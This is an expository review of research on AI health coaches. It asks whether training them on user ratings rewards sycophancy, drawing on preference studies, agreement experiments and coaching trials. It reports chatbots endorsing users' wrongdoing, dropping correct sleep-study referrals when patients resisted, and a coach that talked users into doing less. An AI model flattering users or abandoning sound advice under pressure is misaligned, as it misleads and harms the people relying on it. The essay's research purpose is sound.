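Experts agreed least with both users and the automatic rater on motivational interviewing. Some of this disagreement is unavoidable, because users can judge better than experts whether the coach helped them feel confident. Agreement between users and experts on that question was only 0.18. It was even lower, at 0.12, on whether the coach had explored the user's motivation, which is more worrying because a transcript should contain good evidence of this. Users and experts may have had different ideas of what counts as exploring.

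The automatic rater may also have scored one usability statement backwards. Its agreement with experts was −0.50 on whether the coach had failed to recognise the user's inputs. Its instructions were to give a 5 when a conversation perfectly met the criteria, so it may have given high scores to coaches that understood everything. This error would be easy for a developer to fix, but it would not explain the negative agreement with experts on confidence (−0.28), where a high score was clearly good.

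Newer models seem to be better judges, at least of single replies. *Mind Companion* (2026), a study of a therapy chatbot, compared a language model's scores with those of 11 mental health professionals on ten pairs of replies. The model's scores were too high, averaging 6.65 for GPT-5.2's replies where the professionals' averaged 5.30. But the two sets of scores were closely related, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.86. Scoring every reply too high by the same amount would do little harm when the scores are used as rewards, since only the differences between them matter.

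### The Personal Health Agent's coach

*The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (Heydari, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google research system that combines a data analyst, a medical knowledge expert and a health coach, all built on language models. The Google coach closely resembles the expert-facilitative one. The researchers compared the Google coach with a baseline, the same Gemini model given a general instruction to act as a helpful coach.

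The user results come from the same 31 people, so they are not independent evidence, but Heydari and colleagues report the three experts' views in more detail. Users rated the coach 3.5% higher than the baseline on average, while experts rated it 10.2% higher. They disagreed most about empowerment, which means building trust and guiding users to find their own way. Users preferred the coach on this measure in 48.4% of comparisons, and experts in 69.9%.

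Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward model fitted to the users' choices on empowerment would score the coach 0.06 below the baseline, which is practically a tie, while one fitted to the experts' choices would score it 0.84 above. Training on the users' choices would therefore do almost nothing to encourage empowerment, even though experts considered the coach clearly better at it.

However, the experts were among the people whose advice had shaped the coach's design. They didn't know which coach was which, but they may have favoured this one because it did what they had recommended.

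Users and experts agreed that the coach was worse than the baseline at measuring progress. Users gave the coach 48.7% and the baseline 61.3%, while experts gave them 46.7% and 50.3%. This was an important weakness for someone like Dana. Heydari and colleagues suggest this was because the coach spent more of the conversation on the user's circumstances and goals. They changed the coach's prompt to emphasise tracking before adding it to the full system.

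The gap between lay people and experts was wider in a test of the full system. Language models simulated 50 users, with real wearable data and invented life stories, in conversations with the full system and two simpler ones. Twenty lay evaluators and five experts then judged these conversations, which they had not taken part in. The lay evaluators ranked the full system best overall 48.7% of the time, whereas experts ranked its responses best 80% of the time. The lay evaluators saw little difference between the two simpler systems, but experts put one of them last in two-thirds of comparisons. Heydari and colleagues suspect that lay readers value a single coherent story, while experts are better at noticing shallow or imprecise advice.

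### What users do not notice

A Dutch study found the opposite gap, with users liking the tone more than experts did. Ng, van Dijk and colleagues (2026), in *COACH meets QUORUM*, tested lifestyle advice that GPT-4o wrote for people using a diary app during or after cancer treatment. Nineteen users rated its tone 4.32 out of 5 on average, while six cancer information specialists rated it 3.73. The specialists' comments included complaints that the advice was condescending, too direct or unsympathetic, and objections to its exclamation marks and motivational phrases.

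However, the specialists agreed little about tone. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.15, compared with 0.60 on whether the advice was correct. A company that replaced users' ratings of tone with experts' ratings might mostly be training its model on the tastes of the particular experts it hired.

Users also seemed not to notice factual mistakes about themselves. Two of the developers checked 66 claims about users' diaries and found that about one in five did not match the data. The 19 users' scores and comments did not suggest a serious problem, but the developers' sample was small and may not have included the replies those users rated.

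Agreement can be just as hard to spot. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 answer about 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. It answered each post once with no assigned role, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. Both roles made its replies more soothing. As a friend, it more often endorsed the poster's view of events or other people. As a therapist, it did so less and more often offered another way of seeing the situation.

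Ninety-four lay people then read a sample of the replies. They found the friend's and the therapist's about equally helpful, with averages of 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4. They also looked for endorsement, and by majority vote found 18 of the 30 instances that two clinically trained raters had both marked. Two recent language models agreed fairly well with the trained raters' average endorsement scores, at 0.63 and 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement. The trained raters agreed with each other at only 0.40, so even experts find it hard to judge endorsement consistently.

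These readers did not clearly rate endorsing replies higher, which is some evidence against the idea that people always prefer a chatbot that takes their side. But their ratings would not have discouraged endorsement either. If a company told its coach to talk like a friend and the coach began endorsing users' excuses, helpfulness ratings might not change enough for anyone to notice. However, the readers were judging replies to strangers, not to their own messages.

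### Messages that people preferred to experts'

Users and experts agreed more clearly about MHC-Coach, a Stanford model that writes short motivational messages. Mantena, Johnson and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 3 on 3,268 messages by 25 specialists in fitness, behaviour and health psychology, along with text about exercise and heart health (*Fine-tuning Large Language Models in Behavioral Psychology for Scalable Physical Activity Coaching*, 2025). Each message was written for people at one of five stages of change, from not yet considering exercise to maintaining it.

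They then showed 632 participants in a heart study pairs of messages, one by MHC-Coach and one by a human expert. When the messages matched the participant's stage, 68.0% of participants chose MHC-Coach's more often. Two behavioural scientists who did not know who had written each message also rated MHC-Coach's as more likely to be effective, at 4.4 out of 5 compared with 2.8 for the human experts' messages.

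One of the paper's examples suggests putting ten-minute daily walks in a calendar and starting on Monday, so people may have liked practical advice. But the survey asked them to consider empathy, realism, practicality and encouragement together, so it is impossible to tell which of these decided their choices.

In Stanford's *AI coach rewrites the rules of cardiovascular research* (2026), the cardiologist Fatima Rodriguez credits matching messages to stages. The survey gives little support for this. Even more people (85.4%) preferred MHC-Coach's messages when both sides' messages were general, not matched to a stage. But the general and matched messages were different, so the human experts may have written matched messages that were better than their general ones. The survey also left out the original Llama 3, which might have done just as well without the extra training.

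MHC-Coach's lead was smallest among the 318 people already maintaining regular exercise, 64.5% of whom preferred its messages. The respondents were also an unusual group. They were about 1% of the people the team had emailed, half were 60 or older, and nearly four in five were men.

MHC-Coach was trained on messages written by experts, not on user ratings, but that could change. Mantena and colleagues have published the participants' choices, which other developers could use as preference pairs. Schmiedmayer, Johnson and colleagues, in *Design and Rationale of the My Heart Counts Cardiovascular Health Study*, plan to use reinforcement learning to improve when and where the messages arrive, and to personalise them using objective data and users' feedback. They are already running a trial that compares the messages' effect on step counts with that of generic reminders.

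### What a coach would learn from these preferences

A coach trained on the Google users' rankings would probably learn to ask a few relevant questions, give specific advice, change it when the user objects, and end the conversation promptly. With Dana, it might ask what got in the way on Thursday, suggest ten minutes of walking before she sits down, and try something else if she doesn't like the idea. Such coaching would be better than much of the advice plain chatbots give.

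These preferences therefore don't show that users simply reward flattery. The expert-interrogative coach was told to make people feel heard and validated, but users put it last. Relevant advice and good listening counted in a coach's favour, as did an engaging personality, which had the largest coefficient in the regression. Ziems and colleagues likewise report that GPTCoach's non-judgemental style affected people's experience more than its analysis of their health data did.

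But the Google study did not directly test flattery, because none of the five coaches had instructions to agree with users or make their goals easier. Users might have preferred such a coach to the facilitative ones.

Training on these rankings could also discourage some useful questions. A reward model might learn that asking "why" goes with low ratings, when the problem was a coach that kept asking questions after it should have stopped. The reward model would need enough examples of well-timed questions about motivation to learn the difference.

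Satisfaction ratings would also give a coach little reward for holding users accountable. Users' satisfaction wasn't clearly related to whether a coach helped them set a timeline (−0.01) or ways to measure progress (+0.03). In one published conversation, the directive coach got a user to agree to make two pages of a homemade magazine a day, then arranged to check in at noon the next day. The user rated the coach before that check-in. None of the scenarios Google offered involved reporting back to a coach on an earlier promise, so we can't predict from the rankings how Dana would rate a question about Thursday.

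## What agreeable and challenging chatbots do to the people who use them

Unlike the Google study, several experiments have deliberately varied how much a chatbot agrees with its users, then measured both how much people liked the chatbot and another effect, such as their willingness to apologise to someone. People usually prefer the chatbot that agrees with them. It is less certain whether that chatbot harms them, and most of the evidence concerns quarrels, romantic problems and politics. None of these experiments reports a change in exercise, sleep or any other health behaviour.

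### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 language models approve of what users say they have done or plan to do. On ordinary requests for advice, human respondents approved 39% of the time, and the models approved far more often. When Reddit readers had agreed that a poster was in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. They also endorsed 47% of statements describing harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The paper's headline figure is that models affirm users 49% more often than humans do. This appears to mean percentage points, because the Reddit posts were chosen so that the human approval rate was zero.

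The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 American adults. In two of them, people imagined being the person at fault in a quarrel and read one reply that either approved or disapproved of their actions. In the third, people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after approval than after disapproval, in points on a seven-point scale.

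| | Imagined quarrel, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined quarrel, supposed author varied (801) | Own quarrel, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

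The effects were smallest when people discussed their own quarrels, the situation most like real use, but willingness to make amends still fell by about 10%. These are stated intentions, but people also wrote letters to the other person, and 50% apologised or admitted fault after approval, compared with 75% after disapproval.

A company that trained on these quality ratings, or on survey answers about whether people would come back, would therefore reward the replies that made people less willing to apologise.

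### Tone made little difference

In the experiment that varied tone, half the replies were warm and informal and half were neutral and machine-like. Tone had no clear effect on whether people thought they were right or wanted to make amends, so a company could not have solved the problem by making its chatbot sound less friendly.

The same result is encouraging for a friendly coach, since disapproval was no less effective in a warm tone. It fits the view that warmth and challenge are separate choices, although participants read only a single reply about a quarrel they had imagined. Agreement did increase people's trust in the chatbot's integrity less when the reply was warm.

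Cheng and colleagues also told some participants that a person had written the replies and others that an AI had. Participants who believed they were reading an AI's replies trusted the writer less and rated the replies lower, but the approval in those replies influenced them just as much.

Many people may not recognise this kind of agreement because it can sound like analysis. Stanford University (2026) gives the example of a user who had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model called this unconventional and attributed it to a genuine wish to understand the relationship "beyond material or financial contribution". Participants often described agreeing models as objective or fair, and those who saw the adviser as more objective were more strongly influenced. A health coach that quotes heart rates and sleep scores could easily seem objective while telling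 Dana what she wants to hear.

### A quarrel and a missed walk

Unlike Dana's missed walk, these quarrels involve another person. The agreeing replies were less likely to mention that person's point of view, and Cheng and colleagues suggest that this may be why people became less willing to make amends. In Dana's case, the closest equivalent to the missing point of view is her own earlier wish to climb the hill, which the reply that cut her goal left out. No one has tested whether leaving it out has a similar effect.

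The researchers had compared the models with Reddit readers who had no stake in the quarrel. After a critic named Meng questioned this baseline, they replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026) that the appropriate amount of agreement depends on the role people expect an AI to play. A coach would rightly affirm a client more often than a neutral stranger would. The better comparison for a language-model health coach would be how often good human coaches accept a smaller goal, but nobody has published that figure.

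### Does agreement harden people, or does disagreement soften them?

The quarrel experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition. The researchers had tried neutral replies, but people often took them as approval. The difference in willingness to apologise could therefore come from approval making people less willing, disapproval making them more willing, or both.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) used a more neutral chatbot than the earlier experiments. GPT-4o wrote an ordinary reply, and a second step removed any validating language. In one experiment, 1,099 people had a single conversation about a conflict. Those who talked with an agreeing chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who talked with the neutral one. This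 suggests that disapproval may have caused much of the effect in the earlier experiments, although blaming someone less is different from being ready to apologise.

Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* describes a University of Michigan experiment with contrary results. Atamer and colleagues gave 482 American adults one of three dilemmas with no right answer, such as whether to forgive a partner who had cheated. People made a choice, rated their confidence in it, and then read an AI reply that supported or challenged their reasoning. Supportive replies increased their confidence, while challenging replies did not significantly reduce it. People who were challenged saw the AI as more machine-like, less able to understand emotions, and less appealing to use again for such conversations.

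These results may conflict because the dilemmas were different. In the imagined quarrels, most readers already thought the person was wrong, so there were good arguments for a disapproving reply to use. In the Michigan dilemmas, both sides were defensible, and people could reasonably dismiss the side they disagreed with. Dana's question about whether two walks a week are too many is closer to these. If she tells her coach that one walk is enough and it argues for two, she may keep her opinion and think less of the coach.

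PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* reports three experiments in which chatbots agreed or disagreed with people about political issues such as gun control. In the third, some chatbots gave facts about the topic and others only validated or disagreed. People enjoyed the conversations because of the validation, but their opinions became more extreme because of one-sided facts. They also saw the disagreeing chatbot as biased.

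If this applies to coaching, telling Dana that her day sounds awful would mostly make the conversation more pleasant, while giving her three reasons why rest is better than walking would be more likely to change what she believes about her goal. Users might like both replies, so the company could not tell from a thumbs-up which one was misleading her.

### Enjoying one chatbot and learning from another

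Hall and Hart measured something closer to what a coach is for. Lee describes their experiment in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (2026), a Korean essay on why people choose agreeable AI. Each of the 438 participants picked a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with a chatbot that validated their thinking, one that challenged it, or an unmodified popular model.

People liked the validating chatbot more than the challenging one, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked with the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed answers. The unmodified model had about the same effects as the validating one, which suggests that a coach built on such a model may validate users unless its developer changes that.

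Hall and Hart took the longer answers as a sign that people were thinking harder. In coaching, the value of a longer answer would depend on what it said. If the chatbot challenges Dana, she might write a long paragraph about why her job, her knees and the weather keep her from walking. In motivational interviewing (MI), such arguments against change are called sustain talk, and someone would have to code the answers for it to find out whether the challenge had helped.

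People can also feel they have learned something when they haven't, and the experiment did not check whether they made better decisions. It involved one conversation about one kind of problem. Still, it shows that the choice of survey question can reverse the ranking. A company would keep the validating chatbot if it asked users whether they enjoyed the conversation, but the challenging one if it asked whether they learned anything.

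### Three weeks of advice

People use a coach for weeks, so the longest of these experiments is the most relevant. Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 American adults to an agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks, choosing from 16 topics that each centered on a possibly unwise decision. Some topics involved other people, such as ending a friendship, and others involved the user's own habits, such as neglecting sleep or coping with stress in unhealthy ways. All three chatbots had the same instructions about tone.

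| Measure | Agreeing chatbot compared with neutral |
|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | Higher from the start, and rose faster |
| Helpfulness, and mood straight after a conversation | Higher |
| Intention to act on the chatbot's advice | Higher |
| Emotional well-being over three weeks | No clear difference |
| Willingness to admit that one could be wrong | No clear difference |
| Satisfaction with real-life social contact | 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7 |
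| Time spent with other people | No clear difference |

The best argument for agreement in these results is that users intended more strongly to follow an agreeing chatbot's advice. A coach is useless if people ignore it, and a little agreement might make them more receptive. But the benefit depends on the advice, and an agreeing coach may advise people to do less. If Dana's plan is one walk "whenever you feel up to it", fully intending to follow it won't get her up the hill. The article reports what people intended, but not whether those who talked about neglecting sleep went to bed any earlier.

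Social satisfaction fell by only about a fifth of a point, and the researchers had planned to treat this measure as exploratory. The fall may still matter for accountability. In a separate experiment with 592 people, those who had just talked with the agreeing chatbot expected it to take more effort for a friend, partner or relative to understand them. They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough. After a soothing chat about Thursday's missed walk, Dana might feel the same and not mention it to her daughter, who could have offered to join her on the next one. That is speculation, since people in the three-week experiment did not spend less time with others.

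The challenging chatbot did not clearly drive people away. About 84% of participants given a chatbot completed all 12 conversations, and dropout rates did not differ significantly among the three chatbots. However, participants were paid and received a bonus for finishing, whereas users of a coaching app usually have to pay for it and can leave as soon as it annoys them.

### What people pick when they have a choice

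In another experiment, 500 people discussed a personal problem with each of the three chatbots for three turns, without knowing which was which, and then picked one to continue with. Of these people, 54.6% picked the agreeing chatbot. The paper's test statistic implies that about 25% picked one of the other two and about 20% picked the other, but it doesn't show which chatbot got the larger share.

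People who picked the agreeing chatbot were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who preferred the challenging chatbot more often said that it gave the most objective advice, so at least some users do not see disagreement as bias.

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that letting users choose a chatbot's style is unlikely to be enough to prevent sycophancy. A health coach with "supportive" and "tough" settings would probably have the same problem, because the people who most need the tough setting might not choose it. But almost half of the participants picked a style other than the agreeable one after only a few minutes, so a company that trained one coach on everyone's votes would overrule the preferences of a large minority.

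These results probably exaggerate how much people dislike being challenged by a good coach. The researchers told their challenging chatbot to point out flaws and contradictions in the user's reasoning, which an MI counsellor would call arguing and avoid. None of the experiments tested a chatbot that reminded people of their own goal, asked what had got in the way and left the decision to them. Dana might well prefer such a coach to either the agreeable chatbot or the challenging one.

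### Sleep apnoea and the reluctant patient

The clearest health example tested chatbots rather than people. It concerned sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops or becomes shallow during sleep. Someone using a sleep coach could easily have it without knowing. For a study presented at the European Respiratory Society's 2026 congress, researchers wrote seven fictional patients who all met the guidelines for referral to a sleep study. They wrote two versions of each patient with identical medical facts, one who was cooperative and one who played down the symptoms and resisted seeing a doctor. They then ran 700 scripted conversations with the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok.

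Respiratory Therapy, a trade publication, reports that the chatbots gave correct referral advice in all 350 conversations with cooperative patients. With reluctant patients, they maintained the correct advice in 225 of 350 conversations, or 64%. The facts were the same in both cases, so the chatbots evidently had the medical knowledge they needed but often did not keep to their advice when the patient objected.

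According to epocrates, a medical reference service, the best chatbot stuck to its advice in 85.7% of the reluctant conversations and the worst in 55.7%. If each chatbot had 70 such conversations, the other three averaged 60%, which would make the best one much firmer than the rest. A company choosing a model for its coach could run a test like this first.

Every error went in the direction the patient wanted, but all seven patients needed a referral, so the chatbots had little opportunity to be too cautious. A fuller test would include healthy but worried people, to see whether the chatbots also give in to someone who insists on being ill.

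The result is directly relevant to language-model health coaches, which are not supposed to diagnose but need to recognise when someone should see a doctor. A coach can respect a user's choice without withdrawing its advice. For example, it could tell a reluctant user that the decision is theirs and that it still recommends a sleep study.

The simulation did not include ratings, so it doesn't show that users would have preferred the chatbots that gave in. It also can't show why they gave in. Training on people's preferences is one possible reason, but a model might also treat a patient's milder description of the symptoms as new information. A missed referral is a more serious mistake than an unnecessary cut in Dana's walking goal, and easier to recognise. If chatbots give in about a third of the time when guidelines provide a right answer, there is little reason to expect them to be firmer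 about a walking goal, which has no single right answer.

### When affirmation helps

In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. They found that people dealing with trauma, mental health problems or isolation often sought affirming replies for emotional support. They argue that the effects of agreeable behaviour depend on the situation, and that removing it altogether may be a mistake.

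These posts from a ChatGPT forum are good evidence that some people value affirmation, but weaker evidence that it improves their health. The posters had chosen to use ChatGPT and to write about it, and nobody measured how they were doing. Some people on the forum felt harmed. One user with health anxiety said they asked for figures about illnesses and got them without question, which kept the worry going. A person who seems to want reassurance may need a coach to ask why they are checking again.

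Experiments also suggest that support makes people feel better for a while. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a study of 296 first-year students, who spent two weeks either chatting daily with a supportive chatbot, texting a randomly chosen fellow student or writing a one-sentence journal entry. The chatbot validated their feelings and checked in on them. Students were in a less negative mood after talking with it than after writing in the journal, but only those who texted another student became less lonely. Similarly, in the three-week experiment, the agreeing chatbot improved people's mood after each conversation but not their overall well-being.

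If Dana feels like a failure after missing a walk, a kind reply might still improve her mood enough to stop her from giving up altogether. None of these experiments tested that. They show, however, that feeling better today is poor evidence of a lasting benefit, which is also a reason to distrust ratings collected straight after a chat.

Once students in the loneliness study were no longer required to continue, those paired with another student were the most likely to keep up the daily routine, followed by those with the chatbot and then those with the journal. The chatbot had expressed more empathy than the human partners, but students were more likely to offer support in return when texting a person. In UBC News, lead author Ruo-Ning Li suggests that people need to give support as well as receive it. If that is right, Dana might keep up her walks for longer with a friend who also needs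 encouragement than with a coach that only gives it.

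## Whether a well-liked coach changes behaviour, and for how long

Several trials of AI coaches and companions have measured both what people did and what they thought of the software. Participants mostly liked it or felt close to it, but they did not clearly become more active than people who didn't use it. Most of these trials were too small or too short to settle the question, and none compared a coach trained on user ratings with one that wasn't.

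### What a rating would have to predict

Ratings are a valid surrogate for later behaviour only if coaches that raise ratings also improve later behaviour. A company might instead check whether users who give high ratings are more likely to stay active. This is much easier, but it doesn't show whether a coach that raises ratings also improves behaviour.

In an invented example, half of an app's users are highly motivated and half are not. The company replaces its coach with one that praises users more and asks less of them. Every user's rating goes up by 0.3, and the share who are still active six months later falls by five percentage points in both groups.

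| | Rating, old coach | Still active, old coach | Rating, new coach | Still active, new coach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motivated users | 4.6 | 60% | 4.9 | 55% |
| Other users | 3.8 | 30% | 4.1 | 25% |
| Everyone | 4.2 | 45% | 4.5 | 40% |

With either coach, users who give higher ratings are far more likely to stay active. A rating 0.8 higher goes with activity 30 points higher. The new coach's ratings are 0.3 higher, but activity falls by five points. If higher ratings caused users to stay active, activity would have risen by about 11 points. The correlation stays positive because motivation raises both ratings and activity, and the new coach has not changed who is motivated.

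The correlation comes from comparing Dana with other people who have the same coach. Training changes the coach, so the relevant comparison is between what Dana would do with the old coach and with the new one. Nobody can observe both, but a company could randomly assign people to the two coaches and compare the groups six months later.

The harm would be harder to detect than the improvement in ratings. If ratings have a standard deviation of one point, a trial would need about 175 people per group to detect the rise of 0.3 reliably. To detect the drop from 45% to 40%, it would need about 1,500 per group and six months of follow-up.

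Even a well-run comparison of two coaches would show only the effect of the particular change made between them. If the new coach stopped getting the day of Dana's walk wrong, her rating and her walking might both improve, but if it halved her goal, only her rating might improve. Testing whether higher ratings generally go with changes in behaviour would take many pairs of coaches, including pairs that differ in the ways that training on ratings tends to produce. No one seems to have published such a test for health coaches.

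### Bloom, with and without its coach

*Bloom* (Jörke, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that provides at least one comparison. The app, also called Bloom, runs on the iPhone and comes from the Stanford group that built GPTCoach. Its coach, a cartoon bee called Beebo, runs on GPT-4o and relies on prompting alone. Beebo holds an opening conversation, checks in every week and can chat at any time. Beebo and the user agree on a weekly plan that specifies each activity and its length, intensity and timing. A garden on the phone's lock screen grows as the user completes the plan, and a notification arrives after each planned session.

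The control version kept the plan, garden, charts and notifications but had no language model. People built their plans from menus and typed answers to the same reflective questions Beebo asked, but the app did nothing with the answers.

The researchers randomly assigned 54 Apple Watch owners, most of them not very active, to use a version with the coach (26 people) or without it (28 people) for four weeks in May and June 2025.

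| Measure | With coach | Without coach |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the app on day 1 | 428 seconds | 126 seconds |
| Time in the app on day 28 | 146 seconds | 12 seconds |
| First rating of the experience and advice (1–5) | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| Change in that rating by the end | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| Planned activity completed | 87% | 83% |
| Met the guideline of 150 active minutes a week, before and during the study | 31%, then 74% | 41%, then 71% |

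Over the whole study, people with the coach spent 5.6 times as long in the app as people without it. Chatting accounted for only part of the difference, since they also spent longer on every other screen.

Both groups became significantly more active on all four device measures (steps, distance, exercise time and energy burned), and the difference between the groups was not significant on any of them. The share of people meeting the weekly guideline rose more in the coached group, but the percentages appear to come from the 36 people with enough data on exercise time. If so, the larger rise amounts to about three people.

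The app may not have caused all of the overall rise, either. There was no group without an app, the volunteers earned between $126 and $250, and the three-month baseline included late winter.

### The sign of steadier activity

The control group seemed to start with a larger increase in daily steps, which then faded, while the coached group kept more of its smaller increase. Jörke and colleagues estimate that the coached group began 692 steps a day behind the control group and gained 229 steps a day on it each week.

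The paper describes the 692 steps as an average shortfall. But its published formula numbers the weeks from one to four, which would make 692 the gap projected back to week zero. On that reading, the coached group was about 460 steps a day behind in week one, level in week three and about 220 ahead in week four, and it averaged about 120 behind over the month.

Neither the starting gap nor the weekly gain was statistically significant, so they are weak grounds for extending that line into the following months, when a coach that kept people active would matter most. All four measures differed in the same direction, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because a single walk adds to all of them.

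The trial had little chance of detecting a realistic difference. With 54 people, it could reliably detect only a gap of at least 0.78 standard deviations between the groups, which is large. Trials of health apps commonly find effects of about 0.3, and detecting one that size would take at least 352 people. Jörke and colleagues knew this and designed the study mainly to learn how people experienced the app. The trial's result is compatible with a coach that helped a fair amount, did nothing, or did some harm.

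### Gentle or too gentle

The interviews are more informative about what the coach did. One user complained that Beebo accepted whatever they proposed and "didn't really push me to do anything more". Another said Beebo "kind of was talking me out of doing the work" by asking whether they wanted to do less. That question is very close to the reply that cut Dana's goal to one walk a week.

Others thought Beebo's gentleness was its main strength. One user who had felt overwhelmed by a gym trainer felt supported by Beebo. Another said that because they could move sessions, they did workouts they would otherwise have missed. A third finished the first week's plan, wanted to add strength training, and was relieved when Beebo suggested sticking to three days.

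Nobody had trained Beebo on its users' ratings. Its designers prompted it to suggest changes when a plan looked too ambitious. After an unfinished week, it was supposed to review the person's motivation and obstacles, then propose simpler activities, different times or the same level again. If the user completed the week but was still below the guidelines, it was supposed to discuss a gentle increase. A coach can therefore be too soft for some of its users because its designers chose caution, and GPT-4o's tendencies may have added to this.

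The plan completion rate isn't enough to determine who was right, because it rises whether a coach helps people overcome obstacles or shrinks the plan. The published rate divides completed minutes by planned minutes, so cutting an uncompleted walk from the plan raises it. Coached users edited their plans 6.9 times a week, compared with 5.6 in the control group. It would be more informative to compare what people did each week with the first plan they agreed to that week.

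People in both groups mostly credited the plan, the garden and the notifications with holding them accountable. Hardly anyone named Beebo as the most useful feature. But some felt as if its notifications came from someone, and one liked being asked how a session went instead of whether it had happened.

The coached group's belief that their activity was good for them also rose more than the other group's (by 1.2 points out of 5, compared with 0.8), as did their satisfaction with how active they were (1.4, compared with 1.0). The researchers did not test these differences for significance. Confidence in being able to exercise did not change in either group. If Rothman's account of maintenance is right that satisfaction with results helps people continue, the extra satisfaction could help the coached group stay active later. But people who feel better about the same amount of walking may see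 less reason to do more.

In pilot tests, shorter replies made Beebo seem less empathetic, so its designers let it write longer ones. Users in the main study then complained that it was wordy and repetitive, and many gradually began giving one-word answers.

### A closer bond without more steps

Silacci, Cherubini and colleagues (2026) followed people for much longer in *When Workout Buddies Are Virtual*. Their software, Alex, ran on GPT-4o and was more an exercise partner than a coach. It chatted with users and reported a fictional daily step count of its own, which the model generated to give each person a suitable challenge. If a user and Alex hadn't talked for 24 hours, Alex sent a message at 1 p.m.

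The researchers assigned 280 students at the University of Lausanne to walk alone, with another student, with a version of Alex that looked human, or with a version that looked like a cyborg. Everyone had a goal of 10,000 steps a day. After three months, they removed the partners and the chat, then kept counting steps for another three months.

Students felt a much stronger bond with Alex (about 4.0 to 4.5 on a seven-point scale) than with a human partner (2.5 to 2.7). Some human pairs had never exchanged a message, so they were a weak comparison. Human partners did better on social presence, the sense that someone is really there.

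The bond did not increase walking. Human pairs took significantly more steps than the cyborg group while they had partners and afterwards, but most of that gap existed before the partners were introduced. No other two groups differed significantly in either period.

The figures for change over time are worse for Alex. Relative to their own baselines, both Alex groups fell behind the students walking alone, by about 0.10 standard deviations while Alex was available. Afterwards the gap was 0.12 for the cyborg version and 0.20 for the human-looking one. These differences were statistically significant, whereas the human pairs did not clearly fall behind. The analysis may overstate the certainty of these results because it seems to treat each person's weeks within a period as independent. By the end, 54% of the original students had dropped out or had incomplete data. All the students were also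 at least moderately active before they joined, which left less room for improvement.

Silacci and colleagues interviewed 30 students, and several of those partnered with Alex found it hard to compete with a program that could not walk. One dismissed its step counts as arbitrary numbers. Others found the counts a useful marker and went out for a bit if they saw they were behind. A health coach does not need to pretend to exercise, so Alex's failure may not apply to one. But this is another randomised comparison in which people did not do more with the partner they felt closer to.

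### Better goals, and someone to answer to

A coach might help people by improving their plans, even if they don't feel close to it. *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which 543 people set goals with one of five chatbots. The simplest asked two fixed questions. The others guided people step by step, and some of these added suggestions, personal feedback or both. Guidance and feedback led to better goals and more specific plans for acting on them, but did not make people more committed to their goals or more inclined to carry them out. Someone who judged these chatbots by the quality of the plans would have overestimated their effect on motivation.

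*AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026) measured people's progress on career goals after two weeks. Its 517 participants had either set their goals with Leon, a coach that ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, answered a written questionnaire on much the same topics, or received no support. Leon's users made more progress than people with no support, by 0.33 standard deviations, but not significantly more than people who had answered the questionnaire.

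Leon made people feel more accountable than the questionnaire did. The overall difference in progress was not significant, but in the researchers' model there was an indirect improvement through accountability (0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.31). This is some of the better evidence that people can feel answerable to a language model, but weaker evidence that the feeling caused them to do more. The researchers randomised the coach and not the feeling, so people who were already making progress on their goals may have felt more accountable for them.

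Dana's plan to walk after work is a different sort of goal from a career move, and two weeks allows only four walks. But the questionnaire is a useful comparison for anyone testing a health coach, because some of a conversation's effect may come from getting people to think about what they want.

### Why engaged users do better

Reviews of the field often report that users who engage more have better results. *Systematic review exploring human, AI, and hybrid health coaching* (Loughnane, Laiti and colleagues, 2025) covered 35 studies of digital programmes with a coach. Eighteen used human coaches, 13 used chatbots and four combined people with automated features. Most of the chatbots followed rules or used older language software, so the review provides little evidence about current language models. Only seven of the studies were full-scale randomised trials.

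In one of the chatbot studies, people who had more than six sessions improved their goal-attainment score by 37.6 points on average, compared with 17.6 for those who had fewer. In another, users who were more satisfied and more engaged improved more on every main outcome. Other studies linked heavier use to more physical activity or less anxiety. A company could easily read these results as support for rewarding satisfaction and engagement.

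But there are at least three other explanations. Motivated people may use the coach more and would have done better anyway, as in the invented example. Success may also lead to engagement. If Dana has managed both her walks, she will probably enjoy reporting them on Friday, but if she has missed both, she may not open the app. And people who leave early often provide no final measurements, so the analysis may mostly include people the programme worked for. In the goal-attainment study, 56% of the chatbot group stayed to the end, compared with 70% of the control group.

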